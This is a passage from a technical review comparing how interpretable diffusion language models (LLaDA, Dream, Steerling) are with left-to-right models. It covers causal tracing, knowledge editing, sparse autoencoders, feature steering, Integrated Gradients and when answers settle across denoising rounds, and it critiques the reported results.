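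However, the activations at that site carry information about more than the subject. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found that attention in LLaDA's first layer already brings the wording of the question to the subject's position. When they let the subject's tokens attend only to that wording, 84% of the layer's effect on recall remained. An activation at "Needle" may therefore differ between "is in downtown" and "can be found in the city of", so a researcher can't assume that it represents the Needle alone. GPT models are easier to explain in this respect because the causal mask stops the subject's tokens from attending to the words that follow them.

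Generating text over several rounds also makes models harder to edit. Park and Jo found that edits with one-token answers worked about as well in diffusion models as in left-to-right models, but edits with longer answers failed much more often in diffusion models. The method had prepared the edit only for a completely blank answer, but a diffusion model also has to continue from half-filled answers, such as "Inter" followed by a blank. Preparing the edit for half-filled answers too largely fixed the problem.

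### Sparse autoencoders in diffusion models

*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features on the diffusion models Dream and LLaDA, and on Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B for comparison. Automated explanations of the diffusion models' features seemed meaningful, but such explanations also score well on networks with random weights.

Replacing a left-to-right model's activations with an autoencoder's copies usually makes the model's predictions worse, as it did for GPT-4. In the early layers of the diffusion models, it sometimes improved the predictions. A perfectly faithful copy would leave predictions unchanged, so even an improvement means the copies differ from the original activations. The autoencoder may have removed noise from the blanks, in which case its features describe a slightly different model.

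The team also steered the models by adding single features to their activations. The score rewards text that expresses the feature's concept more strongly, plus 0.3 times any improvement in fluency:

| Layer | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B, better of two autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .04 | .11 |
| 5 | .08 | .12 |
| 10 | .08 | .13 |
| 14 | .14 | .11 |
| 23 | .15 | .24 |
| 27 | −.02 | .38 |

Dream did better at five of the six layers. But the team added the feature to Dream at every position in each of 30 rounds, while Qwen made only one left-to-right pass. Dream's higher scores may come from the extra interventions, so they are weak evidence that its features are clearer.

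### Do attributions add up better?

With more steps, the scores from Integrated Gradients should sum more closely to the difference between the model's output for the input and for the baseline. When Nguyen tested the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, the gap did not shrink reliably. Its median was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. He also tested Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model. The gap for its base version fell steadily, from 47% at 32 steps to 18% at 256. The gap for a version trained to follow instructions reached 13% at 2,048 steps, with small rises along the way.

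This doesn't show that diffusion makes attributions add up, because the two models also differ in architecture, size and training data. Nguyen says the comparison does not isolate the way they generate text. OLMoE's problem comes mostly from its router, which GPT-2, another left-to-right model, doesn't have. When OLMoE's experts were held fixed, its gap also fell smoothly, from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. Steerling had a similar advantage throughout the test, because its main discrete choice, the order in which it fills in blanks, stayed fixed.

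### The case for Steerling

Nguyen works at Guide Labs, the company that makes Steerling. In August 2026 its team argued that masked diffusion suits interpretability better than left-to-right generation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give three reasons:

- The model has learned what a blank means, so researchers can remove a word without creating an unfamiliar input.
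- It predicts several tokens together, which suits concepts that take a whole phrase to express.
- It can fill in tokens in any order, so when someone strengthens a concept, the model can choose where to express it.

Guide Labs has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the first reason is good. Deletion tests and Integrated Gradients both need a placeholder for a missing word, and GPT-2 was never trained with one. The other two reasons concern controlling a model more than explaining it.

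The company's own results suggest that diffusion isn't essential. Steerling's main interpretable part is a module that splits the final list of numbers at each position into known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder:

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

The logits are a linear function of $\bar h$, so we can calculate exactly how much each concept added to a word's score, although a concept's label may still be wrong or incomplete. Madsen and colleagues also put this module into left-to-right models, and their interpretability measures improved with more training computation in both kinds of model. Steerling is only partly two-way. It divides the text into blocks, and each position attends in both directions within its block but only backward to other blocks.

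### Which round settled the answer?

If a GPT model answers "Paris", it produces the word in one step, which a researcher can study. A diffusion model may have ranked "Paris" first for many rounds before making it final, or switched to it late. Nguyen suggests disturbing one round, letting the model finish, and measuring how much less likely the original answer becomes.

Older methods have to be applied across rounds as well as layers. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) applies the logit lens to a range of layers in every round. *TimeROME-DLM* (2026) does the same with causal tracing. In LLaDA, it found the largest effects in roughly layers 8 to 19 during the second and third of eight rounds, but this is an average over only eight facts. Tokens also settle at very different times. *CAI-DLLM* (2026) reports that tokens with a first-round probability above .5 nearly always stopped changing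 within 5 rounds, while those below .25 kept changing for 30 or more.

The order in which Dream fills in blanks strongly affects its accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that it got 8% of grade-school math problems right when it filled in the blanks in random order, and 59% when it started with the positions where its predictions were most certain. With the second order, the features in deep layers also kept changing at positions whose tokens were already fixed, which can't happen in GPT-2.

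In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured when the right answer first became LLaDA's top prediction, counting only problems it went on to solve. This happened by the halfway point for 24.2% of problems when LLaDA filled in confident tokens first, and for 97.2% when it filled in tokens in random order. Part of the difference probably comes from block size, since the confident-first runs worked through the text in blocks of 32 tokens and the random runs treated all 256 as one block. If random order works as badly for LLaDA as for Dream, the solved problems behind the 97.2% may also be mostly easy ones.

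These results make written reasoning harder to use as evidence. When a GPT model writes its steps before its answer, the steps can at least influence the answer. A diffusion model can fill in the answer before the steps above it, and the finished text doesn't show which it wrote first.
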